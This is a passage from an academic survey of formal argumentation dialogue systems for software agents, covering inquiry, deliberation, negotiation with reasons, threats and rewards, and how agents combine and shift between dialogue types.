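Black and Hunter's inquiries involve two agents and return either an argument or nothing. Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka's *Tractable Inquiry in Information-Rich Environments* allows any number of agents, who may join and leave, and defines four possible answers. A statement is true if the available information supports only the statement, false if it supports only its negation, inconsistent if it supports both, and unknown if it supports neither. An inquiry can therefore establish, for example, that the evidence about a suspect's guilt is contradictory. Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka consider resolving the contradiction a task for persuasion.

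Their agents also work backwards from the topic through a query store, but they assert single facts and rules instead of complete arguments. The main design choice is when to stop investigating a question. Agents using the narrow-minded strategy drop a question as soon as they have any evidence about it, while agents using the open-minded strategy never drop one.

Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka prove that the open-minded strategy is sound and complete relative to the pooled beliefs and that the narrow-minded one is neither. In their counterexample, three agents must decide whether to enter a building where a suspect may be holding a hostage. One agent's rule implies that the suspect is inside unless surveillance indicates otherwise. Once the agents have this provisional answer, they close the question of where the suspect is. A surveillance report then undermines the answer, but they don't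 return to the question, so they never use a second rule about an armed suspect and the sound of shots. They conclude that it is unknown whether they should enter, although the pooled information makes it true that they should.

Both strategies have the same upper bound on messages, proportional to the number of agents times the number of relevant facts and rules. The open-minded strategy, though more thorough, can require less computation because the agents work out the answer once at the end instead of updating it after every assertion. This calculation takes polynomial time if there is a fixed limit on how many things each relation can connect. The guarantee again requires that agents withhold nothing relevant and that their beliefs stay fixed during the dialogue.

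### A game for groups of experts

*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents a game based on the needs of medical experts. Its 14 requirements are drawn from 14 articles on communication between medical experts, many of them about meetings where specialists discuss cancer cases. The game has separate locutions for observations, diagnoses, recommendations and concerns. It also distinguishes between asking for a justification of a claim the participant does not accept, an explanation of a claim it accepts but does not understand, and a clarification of a term.

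Besides the usual commitment stores, the game has an agreement store for the whole group. A statement enters it when another participant explicitly agrees, and leaves if someone later questions it. At the end, every unchallenged statement that does not conflict with another also enters the store. The group's recommendation thus comes with a record of its reasons.

This brings back the problem with silence in Mackenzie's DC. In one example, an endocrinologist doubts that a patient needs a particular thyroid test. If the endocrinologist asks why a colleague wants it, the test leaves the agreement store. If the endocrinologist only states a rule that counts against it, the test stays there as an agreed recommendation. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that an unassertive agent may end up committed to things it does not believe. They have not yet shown that the game always terminates or given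 agents a strategy for choosing moves, so the game has no counterpart to the theorems about pooled beliefs.

They tried the game as a chat application with six final-year medical students in two groups of three. Each group had 30 minutes to agree on a diagnosis and advice for a patient with a thyroid disorder. In interviews afterwards, students said the application helped them share knowledge, and one thought it made direct questions less rude because the software prescribed them. But half found a request for justification too aggressive to use in practice. Half also wanted a way to agree only partly.

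The evaluation relied on six students' opinions and had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the game leads to better diagnoses. The first group found it unnatural that the researchers had divided the patient's history among them, so in the second group one student received all of it. That made the task more realistic but removed much of the need to combine information. No conflicts arose in the sessions, so the study could not test how well the game resolves them.

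## Deliberation dialogues: agents deciding what to do

If an inquiry establishes that the river will flood, the water monitors still have to decide what to do. In *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons (2001) proposed the first formal model of general deliberation dialogues.

In Hitchcock and colleagues' account, deliberation differs from persuasion because nobody enters it committed to an answer, and from negotiation because the decision doesn't have to reconcile private interests. Participants may judge the options by different standards, but they should share information and preferences freely, which could harm a negotiator. If they are unwilling to share, the conversation would count as a negotiation under this account.

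Deliberation is hard to separate from negotiation. Friends choosing a restaurant are deliberating, but each may hope to end up at their own favourite. Kok, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Formal Argumentation Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, accept that individual interests also play a part, and most later systems assume that agents want a joint decision but also want to influence it.

### The eight stages

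| Stage | What the participants do |
| --- | --- |
| Open | Raise a governing question about what to do, and join the dialogue |
| Inform | Discuss the question, goals, constraints, relevant facts and the perspectives from which to judge proposals |
| Propose | Suggest actions |
| Consider | Comment on the proposals from various perspectives |
| Revise | Change the question, goals, constraints, perspectives or proposals in the light of the comments, and check facts |
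| Recommend | Put one action forward for decision, and accept it or not |
| Confirm | Each confirm acceptance of the recommended action |
| Close | Leave the dialogue |

Participants can move between stages in any order and as often as they like, within a few constraints. The Open stage comes first and occurs only once. An Inform stage must come before the first instance of any other stage except Open and Close, and someone must propose an action before the participants can consider, revise, recommend or confirm anything. Confirm can only follow Recommend, and once everyone has confirmed, the dialogue must close.

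This freedom reflects the idea, from Harald Wohlrapp's work on argumentation, that people often answer an objection by changing the proposal. For example, if someone objects that malicious relatives could abuse a law permitting euthanasia, the law's supporters might add a requirement that the patient be of sound mind and consent in advance.

Each statement in the dialogue has a type. Besides questions and actions, there are goals (future states that some participant wants), constraints (limits on the possible actions), perspectives (criteria such as cost or risk), facts, and evaluations (assessments of an action against a goal, constraint or perspective). The main locutions are these:

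- *propose* puts forward a statement of any type, without changing the speaker's commitment store.
- *assert* is stronger and adds the statement to the store.
- *prefer* ranks one action above another. It is legal only after someone has asserted an evaluation of each.
- *ask_justify* demands reasons for something a participant has asserted. That participant must retract the statement or defend it in an embedded persuasion dialogue.
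- *move* asks everyone to say whether they support a particular action as the group's decision.

Participants can also retract statements and withdraw from the dialogue. In Hitchcock and colleagues' example, three participants discuss possible health risks from mobile phones.

| Step | Speaker | Contribution | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | P1, P2, P3 | Open and join a dialogue on what to do about the risk | Open |
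| 2 | P2 | propose perspective: degree of risk | Inform |
| 3 | P3 | propose perspective: economic cost | Inform |
| 4 | P1 | propose action: prohibit sales | Propose |
| 5 | P3 | propose action: do nothing | Propose |
| 6 | P1 | assert evaluation: prohibition carries the lowest risk | Consider |
| 7 | P3 | assert evaluation: prohibition has a high economic cost | Consider |
| 8 | P1 | propose action: limit usage | Revise |
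| 9 | P2 | propose perspective: feasibility | Inform |
| 10 | P2 | assert evaluation: limiting usage is impractical | Consider |
| 11 | P1 | prefer prohibiting sales to limiting usage | Consider |

The example stops there. P1 could continue by using *move* to recommend prohibition. P2 and P3 would have to assert that action, and then all three would have to assert it again in the Confirm stage. P3, who thinks prohibition costs too much, can block the decision by saying nothing. The rules give the agents no way to settle whether risk matters more than cost. Hitchcock and colleagues left arguments about the importance of perspectives, and voting as an alternative to unanimity, for future work.

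### Proposing what nobody can yet defend

Designers of agent protocols often let an agent say only what it already has an acceptable argument for. Hitchcock and colleagues call this condition narrow rationality and argue that it is wrong for deliberation. The group's best option may be one that no single member can justify, because the argument for it needs information from several members.

Suppose that opening an old relief channel would protect the town. Upper knows that the channel can carry enough water, and Lower knows that the land beside it is empty, but neither knows both facts. Neither has an acceptable argument for opening the channel, so under the narrow condition neither may suggest it. An inquiry could combine what they know, but only if someone first raised the channel as a topic.

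In the eight-stage model, either agent can propose the channel without defending it, because *propose* creates no commitment and *ask_justify* applies only to assertions. Hitchcock and colleagues welcome even whimsical proposals, since these can lead people to more creative options. But nothing limits the number of bad proposals. The model also doesn't specify how a program would come up with a good option that it cannot justify. It requires agents to have a mechanism for proposing options, but the designer must work out the details.

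### Arguments for an action

The eight-stage model also leaves largely open what an argument for an action should contain. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) starts from the traditional form, the practical syllogism. An example is "I have to be in London at 4.15, and the 2.30 train will get me there by then, so I'll catch the 2.30." Someone can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because there may be another way to get there, or the journey may rule out something more worthwhile or have bad side effects. People with the same complete information can also rationally choose different actions, whereas Atkinson and colleagues think the same information would leave only one rational choice of beliefs.

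They therefore treat an argument for an action as a presumption, which stands unless someone asks a critical question that has no satisfactory answer. Their scheme has five parts, shown here with their example of a speaker in Liverpool.

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Circumstances | A friend is in London and about to leave for Australia |
| Action | Catch the 1.30 train |
| Result | Being in London before 4.30 |
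| Goal | Seeing the friend before he leaves |
| Value | Friendship |

Earlier versions of the scheme combined the result, the goal and the value. Separating them is useful because each allows different alternatives. If the speaker only needs to be in London, driving there would do. If the goal is to see the friend, they could meet at Heathrow Airport instead. If what matters is the friendship, a telephone call and an apology may be enough.

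Walton had listed four critical questions for his version, and Atkinson and colleagues expanded them to sixteen. They include the following:

- Are the circumstances as described?
- Would the action have the stated result?
- Is there another way to achieve the same goal, or to promote the same value?
- Does the action have a side effect that harms this value or another one?
- Does it rule out another action that would promote some other value?
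- Is the value a legitimate one?

Atkinson and colleagues designed a protocol in which one agent tries to persuade another to act. Kok and colleagues point out that it covers only a single proposal, which makes it persuasion about action rather than deliberation. But the argument scheme it uses also works when agents compare several actions.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Black and Atkinson's *Agreeing what to do* uses the scheme in a deliberation system for two agents with a shared goal. Each argument links an action to the goal it would achieve and a value it would promote or demote. Each agent has a private ranking of the values, and this ranking determines which attacks succeed for that agent. An objection to an action defeats an argument for it unless the agent ranks the value behind the argument higher. Arguments for different actions also attack each other, and the one with the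 higher-ranked value defeats the other. An action is *agreeable* to an agent if the agent accepts at least one argument for it, given its own arguments and those it has heard.

At each turn, an agent makes the first of these moves that is available:

1. Agree to an agreeable action.
2. Assert an argument for an agreeable action.
3. Assert an argument against a proposed action that it does not find agreeable.
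4. Propose to close the dialogue.

The dialogue succeeds when both agents agree to the same action in consecutive moves, and fails when both propose to close. In one example, the second agent suggests a Chinese restaurant because it is cheap. The first replies that an Italian restaurant is cheap too, and the second agrees to go there because it cares most about cost. The first also agrees, but its reason, which it never mentions, is that the restaurant is nearby.

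Black and Atkinson prove that every dialogue ends and that any action the agents agree on is agreeable to both at that point. They also prove that if some action is agreeable to both when the dialogue ends, the dialogue succeeds. But each agent may have heard only some of the other's arguments by then, so they can miss an action that both would accept if they knew all the arguments.

Black and Atkinson show this with an abstract example, which the following story fills in. Ann and Ben are considering a harbour restaurant.

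| | Ann | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments for going | It has live music | It has good seafood; it is cheap |
| Arguments against | It is far away | None |
| Ranking of values | Food, distance, cost, music | Music, distance, cost, food |

Ben says that the restaurant is cheap. Ann cares more about distance than cost, so she objects that it is far away. Ben also ranks distance above both cost and food, so now neither of them wants to go, and they don't mention the seafood or the music. The dialogue fails, although each had an argument that would have convinced the other. If Ben had begun with the seafood, they would have agreed.

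Black and Atkinson (2011), in *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, try to prevent such failures by having each agent estimate which value is most likely to persuade the other. When an argument based on a value does not lead to agreement, the agent lowers its estimate for that value. Black and Atkinson prove that when an action would be agreeable to both agents given all their arguments, the dialogue succeeds if, at some point, one agent finds that action agreeable and knows exactly which value would persuade the other agent.

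Even then, the agents may agree on the wrong action. Suppose Ann knows that the harbour restaurant is noisy and that a bistro is close by, while Ben knows that the harbour restaurant has good seafood but is expensive. Ann ranks cost first, then food, distance and quiet. Ben ranks quiet first, then food, distance and cost. Ben suggests the harbour restaurant for its seafood, and Ann agrees. If they had shared everything they knew, Ann would have rejected the harbour restaurant because of its price and Ben because of its noise, and both would have chosen the bistro.

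Neither agent lied, but neither mentioned a drawback that mattered mainly to the other, because under this strategy agents object only to actions they do not find agreeable. The exhaustive strategy for inquiries, by contrast, requires agents to disclose every relevant fact.

Sometimes agents cannot agree, whichever arguments they choose to present. This happens when each agent has only one argument, each for a different action, and ranks the value its own argument promotes above the other's. Black and Atkinson suggest letting agents compromise on their rankings, which would bring the dialogue closer to negotiation.

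### Keeping track of several proposals

The framework of Kok and colleagues adapts Prakken's 2005 persuasion framework to more than two agents and more than one proposal. Each proposal begins its own tree of replies:

| Locution | Attacking replies | Surrendering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| propose *P* | why-propose *P*, reject *P* | None |
| reject *P* | why-reject *P* | None |
| why-propose *P* | An argument for *P* | drop-propose *P* |
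| why-reject *P* | An argument against *P* | drop-reject *P* |

An argument given in answer to either question must explain how the action would achieve or fail to achieve the shared goal. Participants can challenge and attack these arguments much as in Prakken's framework, and each move is again *in* or *out*. With several agents, however, surrendering settles a point only when all of them have done so.

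A proposal is *justifiable* if its opening move is *in*, *invalid* if its proposer has dropped it, and *defensible* otherwise. Agents can also state preferences between proposals. The designer chooses how to select the winner, for example by a vote, by letting one agent decide, or by a formula combining the agents' preferences with the status of the proposals. Kok and colleagues object that a simple vote at the end of the eight-stage model would ignore what the arguments had established.

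In their example, three agents are deciding where to eat. The first proposes a pizzeria because the pizza is tasty, and the second replies that the toppings are dull. The second proposes a bistro for its steaks, and the third adds that it has great seafood. The first then objects that the bistro no longer serves steak, but the proposal stays *in* because of the seafood argument. The second also proposes a pub, which the first rejects without giving a reason, and nobody asks for one.

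At the end of the dialogue, the bistro is justifiable, and the pizzeria and the pub are both defensible. This classification does not distinguish the pizzeria, which faces an unanswered argument, from the pub, which faces only a refusal. The first agent still prefers the pizzeria, so it could have blocked the bistro under the unanimity rule of the eight-stage model.

### Does arguing lead to better decisions?

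Kok, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the Benefits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*, tested a slightly simpler version of the framework in 1,000 computer-generated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agents a shared goal, along with their own goals, beliefs and known options. The agents could argue about proposals in one condition, but only propose and reject them in the other. The researchers measured success by the total utility of the chosen option to all the agents.

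| Average per dialogue | Arguing | Not arguing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves | About 26 | About 14 |
| Total utility | About 10 | About 5 |

Agents that argued took nearly twice as many moves as agents that did not, but achieved double the utility. Much of the difference in utility came from dialogues in which the non-arguing agents rejected every proposal, leaving no outcome and a utility of zero. Arguing agents could defend a rejected proposal and make it available again.

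Kok and colleagues also tried a third strategy, in which agents proposed every option they knew and never evaluated or rejected any. This strategy achieved about the same utility as arguing, which suggests that the benefit of arguing came mainly from avoiding deadlock rather than from finding better options. Kok and colleagues respond that arguing still lets agents pursue their own interests and produces a record of which proposals were clearly poor, but they leave open how best to use that record.

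In *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, Black and Bentley (2011) had already tested Black and Atkinson's original system. They generated random arguments about two to ten actions and two to ten values, and divided them equally between two agents. They compared the dialogues with a method in which the agents exchanged no arguments and looked for an action that both already found agreeable. An outcome scored 3 if it was agreeable to both agents given all their arguments, 2 if agreeable to one, 1 if agreeable to neither, and 0 if they reached no agreement.

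Black and Bentley ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, and the method with arguments scored better than the one without in every combination. But even the worst agreement scores higher than no agreement, so this result may partly reflect how often the agents agreed. The scoring also disadvantaged the method without arguments, because when that method found several acceptable actions, they counted only the worst.

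### New information and when to stop

Walton, Toniolo and Norman (2014), in *Missing Phases of Deliberation Dialogue for Real Applications*, criticise the eight-stage model for assuming that participants have all the facts before they discuss proposals. They say the model allows participants to add facts to their commitment stores only in the Inform stage. In one of their examples, Brian's printer leaves a black line on scanned pages, and the line remains after he follows the steps in a troubleshooting guide. An agent acting for him would have to record this new fact, or it would keep recommending the same steps.

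They criticize the later journal version, *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue* (McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, 2007). The 2001 rules by Hitchcock and colleagues do not have this limitation. Participants can return to the Inform stage at any time, as they did in the mobile phone example, and any participant can assert a fact without meeting a special condition. Brian's agent could therefore assert that the line is still there. However, the rules do not require agents to volunteer new information or to reconsider their proposals when they receive it.

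The criticism applies better to Black and Atkinson's system, which assumes that the agents have already settled the facts of their situation and gives them no move to revise those facts.

Walton, Toniolo and Norman, in *Towards a Richer Model of Deliberation Dialogue*, add a locution, *disclose*, with which an agent can volunteer information about its circumstances. They tested it on 275 pairs of plans, with one plan in each pair for a humanitarian organisation and the other for a local authority after a disaster. The plans averaged five objectives and 50 actions, and each pair began with 25 to 75 conflicts. In one example, the authority must shut off a water supply that the other agent needs for a field hospital. Once the other agent learns that the water is contaminated, it can decide to build the hospital elsewhere.

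| Median result | With *disclose* | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicts solved | 48% | 30% |
| Conflicts removed by dropping goals | 24% | 43% |
| Arguments exchanged | 39 | 11 |

Agents without *disclose* could still explain their circumstances when asked, so the experiment specifically supports volunteering information. It does not test how agents respond when the world changes during a dialogue, because they disclosed only information about plans and obligations they already had.

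If new information can always reopen the discussion, the participants also need a way to decide when to stop. Walton and colleagues propose ten criteria, including whether the participants have considered every proposal they should have, how accurate and complete their information is, and how thoroughly they have argued about each proposal. The participants should close the dialogue when they agree it has met the criteria, or vote if they run out of time.

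These criteria are difficult for participants to apply during a dialogue. They may not know that they have overlooked a proposal, and they could argue indefinitely about whether they have been thorough enough. In the experiment, Walton and colleagues measured thoroughness by the number of arguments, but agents could add arguments without improving the discussion.

They also argue that a deliberation can succeed without reaching a decision if the participants learn what is wrong with the proposals, and that such a dialogue would presumably count as a failure under the eight-stage model. The 2001 rules do allow a dialogue to end normally without a decision, but provide no way to record what the participants have learned.

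## Negotiation in which agents give reasons

Each party to a negotiation wants something that the other controls. They can bargain by exchanging offers until both accept one, but Sycara (1990) argued in *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation* that persuasion is central to negotiation. Sycara built this idea into PERSUADER, a program for labour negotiations.

*A formal analysis of the role of argumentation in negotiation dialogues* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2012) illustrates what reasons can add with an example of two professors hiring a research assistant. The first prefers Carla to John and John to Mary, while the second prefers John to Carla and Carla to Mary. If they can only name candidates, either one of them gives in, they settle for Mary, or they hire nobody. If they can give reasons, the first can point out that Carla has the better publications and recently did interesting work on the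 second professor's own topic. The second didn't know this and now prefers Carla too.

### Requests, promises and offers

Negotiation protocols add locutions for bargaining to those for persuasion. Their names and exact rules vary. Since a commitment in a negotiation concerns goods or services, the main ones would normally work like this:

| Locution | Example | Resulting commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
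| request | Upper asks Lower to open its sluice | None for Upper, but Lower may owe an answer |
| promise | Upper says it will lend Lower a pump if Lower opens the sluice | Upper must lend the pump once Lower opens the sluice |
| offer | Upper proposes to exchange the pump for the sluice opening | Upper must go through with the exchange if Lower accepts |
| accept | Lower takes the offer | Both must do their part |
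| refuse | Lower turns the offer down | None, and Upper is free of its offer |

A commitment store can record that Upper owes Lower a pump, but somebody still has to check that the pump arrives.

Negotiating agents can give reasons for their moves. In *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, Parsons, Sierra and Jennings describe a model in which an agent can accept a proposal, criticise it, make a counter-proposal or withdraw, and can usually explain why. If an agent explains that it refused a service because it needs a different one, the other side knows what to offer next. *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, by van Veenen and Prakken, also lets the other side dispute the reason for a refusal, so the agents switch from bargaining to persuasion and back.

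### The picture and the mirror

Parsons and colleagues illustrate their model with two home-improvement agents.

| | Agent *a* | Agent *b* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Hang a picture | Hang a mirror |
| Has | Picture, hammer, screw, screwdriver | Mirror, nail |
| Knows how to hang | A picture with a hammer and nail; a mirror with a screw and screwdriver | A mirror with a hammer and nail |

Both agents want the only nail. The negotiation goes as follows:

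1. *a* works backwards from its goal, finds that it needs a nail, and asks *b* for one. It sends its reasoning along with the request.
2. *b* knows only one way to hang a mirror, and that way needs the nail. It sends this argument back as its reason for refusing.
3. *a* replies that a screw and screwdriver would also hang the mirror, and that it has no use for them itself and would hand them over if asked.
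4. *b* finds no argument against this and gives up the nail. It then asks for the screw and screwdriver, and both agents reach their goals.

*b*'s refusal depended on a planning rule. An agent that knows only one way to achieve a goal must intend to get everything that way requires. Once *b* learns of a second way, the rule no longer makes it keep the nail. (*b* has no hammer, so it could not have hung the mirror with the nail alone, but neither agent mentions this.)

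Offers alone would probably have failed here. If *a* had simply offered the screw and screwdriver in exchange for the nail, *b* would not have known what to do with them.

The solution also depended on *b* revealing why it wanted the nail. Iyad Rahwan and colleagues later developed this approach as interest-based negotiation, in which agents disclose the goals behind their demands and look for other ways to achieve them. Although only one agent can have the nail, both can achieve their goals of hanging a picture and a mirror.

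Revealing a goal can be risky because the other side learns how much it could charge. Parsons and colleagues accept that an agent may withhold its reasons when disclosing them would hurt it. They suggest that explanations would speed up agreement, but they did not test this.

### What reasons can and cannot settle

*A Unified and General Framework for Argumentation-based Negotiation* (Amgoud, Dimopoulos and Moraitis, 2007) defines more generally when reasons lead to agreement. Two agents share a fixed list of possible offers, such as towns where they could meet. Each agent has its own arguments for offers or beliefs, and its own ranking of their strength. Arguments for different offers attack each other because the agents can choose only one. An argument for an offer cannot attack an argument for a belief, which rules out wishful thinking. An attack fails if the agent ranks the target at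 least as high as the attacker.

Each agent computes the extensions of its own framework, using for example the grounded or preferred semantics, and sorts the offers into four classes, from best to worst:

| Class | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Acceptable | At least one argument for the offer is in every extension |
| Negotiable | Every argument for it is in some extensions but not in all |
| Non-supported | None of the other conditions holds, typically because the agent has no argument for it |
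| Rejected | It has arguments, but none of them is in any extension |

An agent proposes offers from its best available class and never proposes a rejected offer. It can defend an offer as long as it has a new argument for it or a new reply to the other side's arguments. When it has neither, it concedes by moving on to other offers, if necessary from a lower class. The agents have agreed once both have made the same offer.

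A meeting between Pat and Chris, who have to choose York or Leeds, can illustrate two of the paper's abstract examples. York has the faster train, and Leeds has the better meeting room. In the first example, both care more about the train, but only Chris knows that the line to York is closed. Pat proposes York and Chris proposes Leeds. Pat gives the faster train as a reason, and Chris replies that the line is closed. Pat now rejects York and finds Leeds acceptable, so Pat proposes Leeds too.

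In the second example the line is open, and both know about the train and the room. Pat cares more about the train and Chris about the room. Neither can tell the other anything new, so the negotiation fails. In this framework, reasons can resolve a disagreement that comes from different information but not one that comes from different priorities, because each agent's ranking of arguments stays fixed.

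Amgoud and colleagues state three main results:

- Every negotiation ends.
- If some offer is acceptable to both agents at some step, the negotiation ends with such an offer.
- If the agents agree on an offer, there was a step at which neither rejected it. If they fail to agree, there was never such an offer.

The last result does not guarantee that both agents still want the deal at the end. Pat might propose York, hear a decisive objection to it, and still be bound to York if Chris proposes it later, because the rules only require that both agents have made the same offer.

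The paper leaves out the proofs, and another of its theorems seems wrong as stated. According to this theorem, an agent has no acceptable offer if all its arguments support offers and it never ranks two of them equally. Pat, in the second example, meets both conditions but finds York acceptable.

Amgoud and Vesic compare negotiation that includes arguments with negotiation by offers alone. They call an offer ideal if each agent would accept it after learning all the other's arguments. They prove that if no offer is acceptable to both agents at the start, exchanging offers alone can never produce one. They also prove that if an ideal offer exists, some exchange of arguments makes it acceptable to both.

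The first half of this result is close to true by definition, since only arguments can change an agent's preferences in the model. Real offers can carry information too. For instance, a buyer may become suspicious when a seller suddenly halves the price. The second half shows only that a suitable exchange exists. The analysis leaves out strategy, so the agents may never find that exchange.

Amgoud and Vesic also conclude that arguing never makes the outcome worse, even though two agents may start with an offer that both accept and have no such offer left once they have shared all their arguments. Amgoud and Vesic treat this as an improvement because each agent now chooses with more information, but an agent that badly needed a deal might disagree.

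### Threats, rewards and appeals

*Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1998) takes six kinds of argument from human negotiation and gives agents rules for producing and judging them. Many of its examples involve self-interested robots, each with a different skill, collecting minerals on Mars. The table lists the arguments from weakest to strongest, the order in which an agent tries them.

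| Argument | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Appeal to prevailing practice | Other robots have worked in this heat without harm |
| Counterexample | You withstood greater heat yourself in the past two days |
| Appeal to a past promise | You promised to help me sort my samples |
| Appeal to self-interest | If we both dig here on Tuesday, we will both get almost nothing |
| Promise of a reward | If you scan this area for me, I will remove the debris from your samples |
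| Threat | If you don't scan this area for me, I will smash your camera lens |

If the speaker is telling the truth, the first four arguments describe something that is already the case. With a reward or a threat, the speaker adds a new consequence. A robot that gives in to a threat against its lens is worse off than if nobody had approached it, so an agreement does not always mean that both sides have gained.

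To construct a threat, an agent looks for a goal that the other agent wants very much and that it does not share, then for an action that would prevent the other agent from achieving that goal. Goals that agents disclose in interest-based negotiation would also be useful for constructing threats.

An agent that receives a threat has to judge whether the speaker would carry it out, which usually harms the speaker too. A threat is always credible if the hearer knows the speaker has already arranged to carry it out. Otherwise the speaker's main reason to follow through is to protect its reputation, so such threats are pointless against an agent with no memory.

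An agent rejects a request that conflicts with its current goals and comes with an unconvincing argument, and accepts one that has a convincing argument and no conflict. In other cases it calculates a score, starting from this formula:

((*N* + 1)/(*D* + 1) + 2(*N*′ + 1)/(*D*′ + 1)) × *V*/*W*

Here *N* is the number of actions in the agent's plan if it refuses, and *D* the number if it agrees. *N*′ and *D*′ count only the actions it would have to persuade others to take. These get double weight because persuasion takes time and may fail. *V* is the value of the goals it would achieve by agreeing, and *W* is the value of those it would achieve by refusing. A request that changes nothing scores 3. If agreeing lengthens the plan from five actions to seven and changes nothing else, the first fraction falls to 6/8 and the score to 2.75. The agent agrees if the score exceeds a threshold set by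 its designer.

### False and selective reasons

A self-interested agent has an incentive to give whichever reason gets it the best deal, true or not. In the picture-and-mirror example, *b* accepts the new way to hang a mirror because both agents follow a rule called Trust, which makes them believe whatever the other reports. If *a* had made up the method, *b* would still have given up the nail. Agents in the framework of Amgoud and colleagues are less gullible, since they can defeat an argument with a better one. But they add every argument they hear to their own stock, so a false argument can still persuade them if they cannot defeat it.

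Kraus and colleagues assume that agents may lie. In their system, the hearer evaluates a message before letting it change any beliefs. If the speaker appeals to a past promise, the hearer checks its memory for one. If the speaker says that an action would serve the hearer's interests, the hearer checks whether it would. If the speaker offers a reward or makes a threat, the hearer considers how reliably the speaker has kept its promises and how often it has carried out its threats.

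These checks work only if the hearer can find out the truth or has dealt with the speaker before. They are little help with a first-time seller who says that a service is expensive to provide. Allowing agents to dispute reasons, as van Veenen and Prakken do, can expose a flawed reason, but only if the other agent knows something that counts against it. A true but one-sided reason can pass all these checks. For example, the first professor could praise Carla's publications and not mention a poor reference.

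### When arguing is worth the cost

Constructing and evaluating arguments takes time and computation, and agents can often deal with a conflict in other ways. In *Is it worth arguing?*, Karunatillake and Jennings simulated agents that had to allocate tasks among themselves. When a conflict arose, agents could argue, evade it by finding another means to the same end, or re-plan by changing what they intended to do. Arguing was effective when resources were scarce. When resources were more plentiful, it was less efficient and less effective than evasion and re-planning. This makes sense, because an agent that is refused can then go elsewhere.

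Later simulations by Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues confirmed that the benefit of arguing falls as resources increase. They also found that agents with imperfect knowledge did better if they argued, and that arguing early in a negotiation was more efficient than arguing late. In related work, Karunatillake found that agents that chose when to argue had lower costs and better results than those that argued exhaustively.

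Having enough alternatives largely made up for not giving reasons, as in Kok and colleagues' deliberation experiments. The result on imperfect knowledge fits the York and Leeds example, where Chris's reason worked because Pat had not heard about the closed line.

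## Combining dialogues and placing one inside another

Agents that interrupt their bargaining to dispute a reason, then resume it, are using two types of dialogue in one conversation. McBurney and Parsons (2000), in *A formal framework for inter-agent dialogues*, point out that most conversations mix types, and give a purchase as an example. The buyer first asks the seller for information. The seller then tries to persuade the buyer that some feature of the product matters. Finally, they bargain by trading concessions. Real purchases often depart from this order, because either party may ask for more information during the bargaining.

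A program that takes part in such a conversation therefore has to keep track of which type it is in.

### Legitimate and illegitimate shifts

Walton and Krabbe call a change from one type of dialogue to another a shift. Simon Wells and Chris Reed summarise their account in *Knowing when to bargain* (in Grasso, Kibble and Reed's *CMNA VI*, 2006). A shift is legitimate if it is constructive and all the parties agree to it, and illegitimate if it is concealed or otherwise inappropriate.

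Walton and Krabbe illustrate an illegitimate shift with a finance minister who has profited from certain tax exemptions. The minister argues that the exemptions should be allowed for the time being, without penalties. He then tells his critics that if they don't press for penalties, he won't oppose a bill that benefits them. Walton and Krabbe call this the fallacy of bargaining, because he makes an offer when he owes his critics an argument.

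It can also be reasonable to bargain after persuasion fails. In Wells and Reed's example, Harry and Sally each think the other should do the washing up, and neither can convince the other. Harry then agrees to do it if Sally takes the rubbish out. Sally's arguments haven't improved, but both can see that they are now bargaining, and both want the matter settled.

Walton explains several traditional fallacies, including personal attacks and slippery slope arguments, as shifts from one type of dialogue to another. According to *Between fallacies and more fallacies?* (Žagar, 2018), Walton judges a particular case by identifying the original type of dialogue and asking whether the new one supports its goals, or at least lets the parties keep pursuing them. He also asks whether the parties agreed to the shift.

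Both questions are necessary because, if the critics accept the minister's deal, all the participants have agreed to bargain without settling whether he deserves a penalty.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007), in *The Contextuality of Fallacies*, object that the notion of a dialogue type mixes a kind of event that actually occurs with a model of how people ought to argue. This makes Walton's test harder to apply. Parliamentary debates, for instance, often include deals, so whether the minister's offer is out of place depends on whether one judges it by usual practice or by an ideal.

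### Dialogue frames

In 1998 Reed proposed dialogue frames, a way to represent mixed conversations between software agents. In the model, which *Modelling Dialogue Types* (2007) excerpts, each agent has beliefs, contracts and plans. Persuasion, inquiry and information-seeking concern beliefs, negotiation concerns contracts, and deliberation concerns plans.

McBurney and Parsons describe a frame as having four parts: the type of dialogue, the kind of object it concerns, the specific topic, and the sequence of utterances. If Upper tries to convince Lower that the river will flood tonight, the frame would contain "persuasion", "belief", "the river will flood tonight" and a list of everything both agents said. An agent can also use an utterance to request a switch to another type of dialogue. If the other agent agrees, the new dialogue continues until it is complete or the agents switch again.

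McBurney and Parsons compare frames to tape recordings. A frame records what the agents said but has no rules for what they may say next, so a program cannot use it to conduct a conversation.

### Agent dialogue frameworks

McBurney and Parsons wanted a representation that could also generate dialogues. Their agent dialogue frameworks have three layers:

- The topic layer is a logical language for the subjects under discussion.
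- The dialogue layer contains the games. Each game consists of its locutions, its rules for combining them, its termination rules and its commitment rules. A termination rule is a function that returns 1 if the dialogue is over and 0 if it continues.
- The control layer contains dialogues about dialogues. In BEGIN(*G*(*p*)), the agents discuss whether to start a dialogue of type *G* about *p*, and in END(*G*(*p*)) they discuss whether to stop it.

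A dialogue can start only if every participant consents. Every game also has a locution that any participant may use at any time to propose returning to the control layer.

The agents can combine dialogues *G* and *H* in five ways:

- Repeating, *G*ⁿ: they conduct *G* *n* times, each time to its normal end.
- Sequencing, *G*; *H*: they finish *G* and then immediately start *H*.
- Running in parallel, *G* ∩ *H*: they conduct both at once until both are complete. Investigators of an air crash often divide their inquiry in this way.
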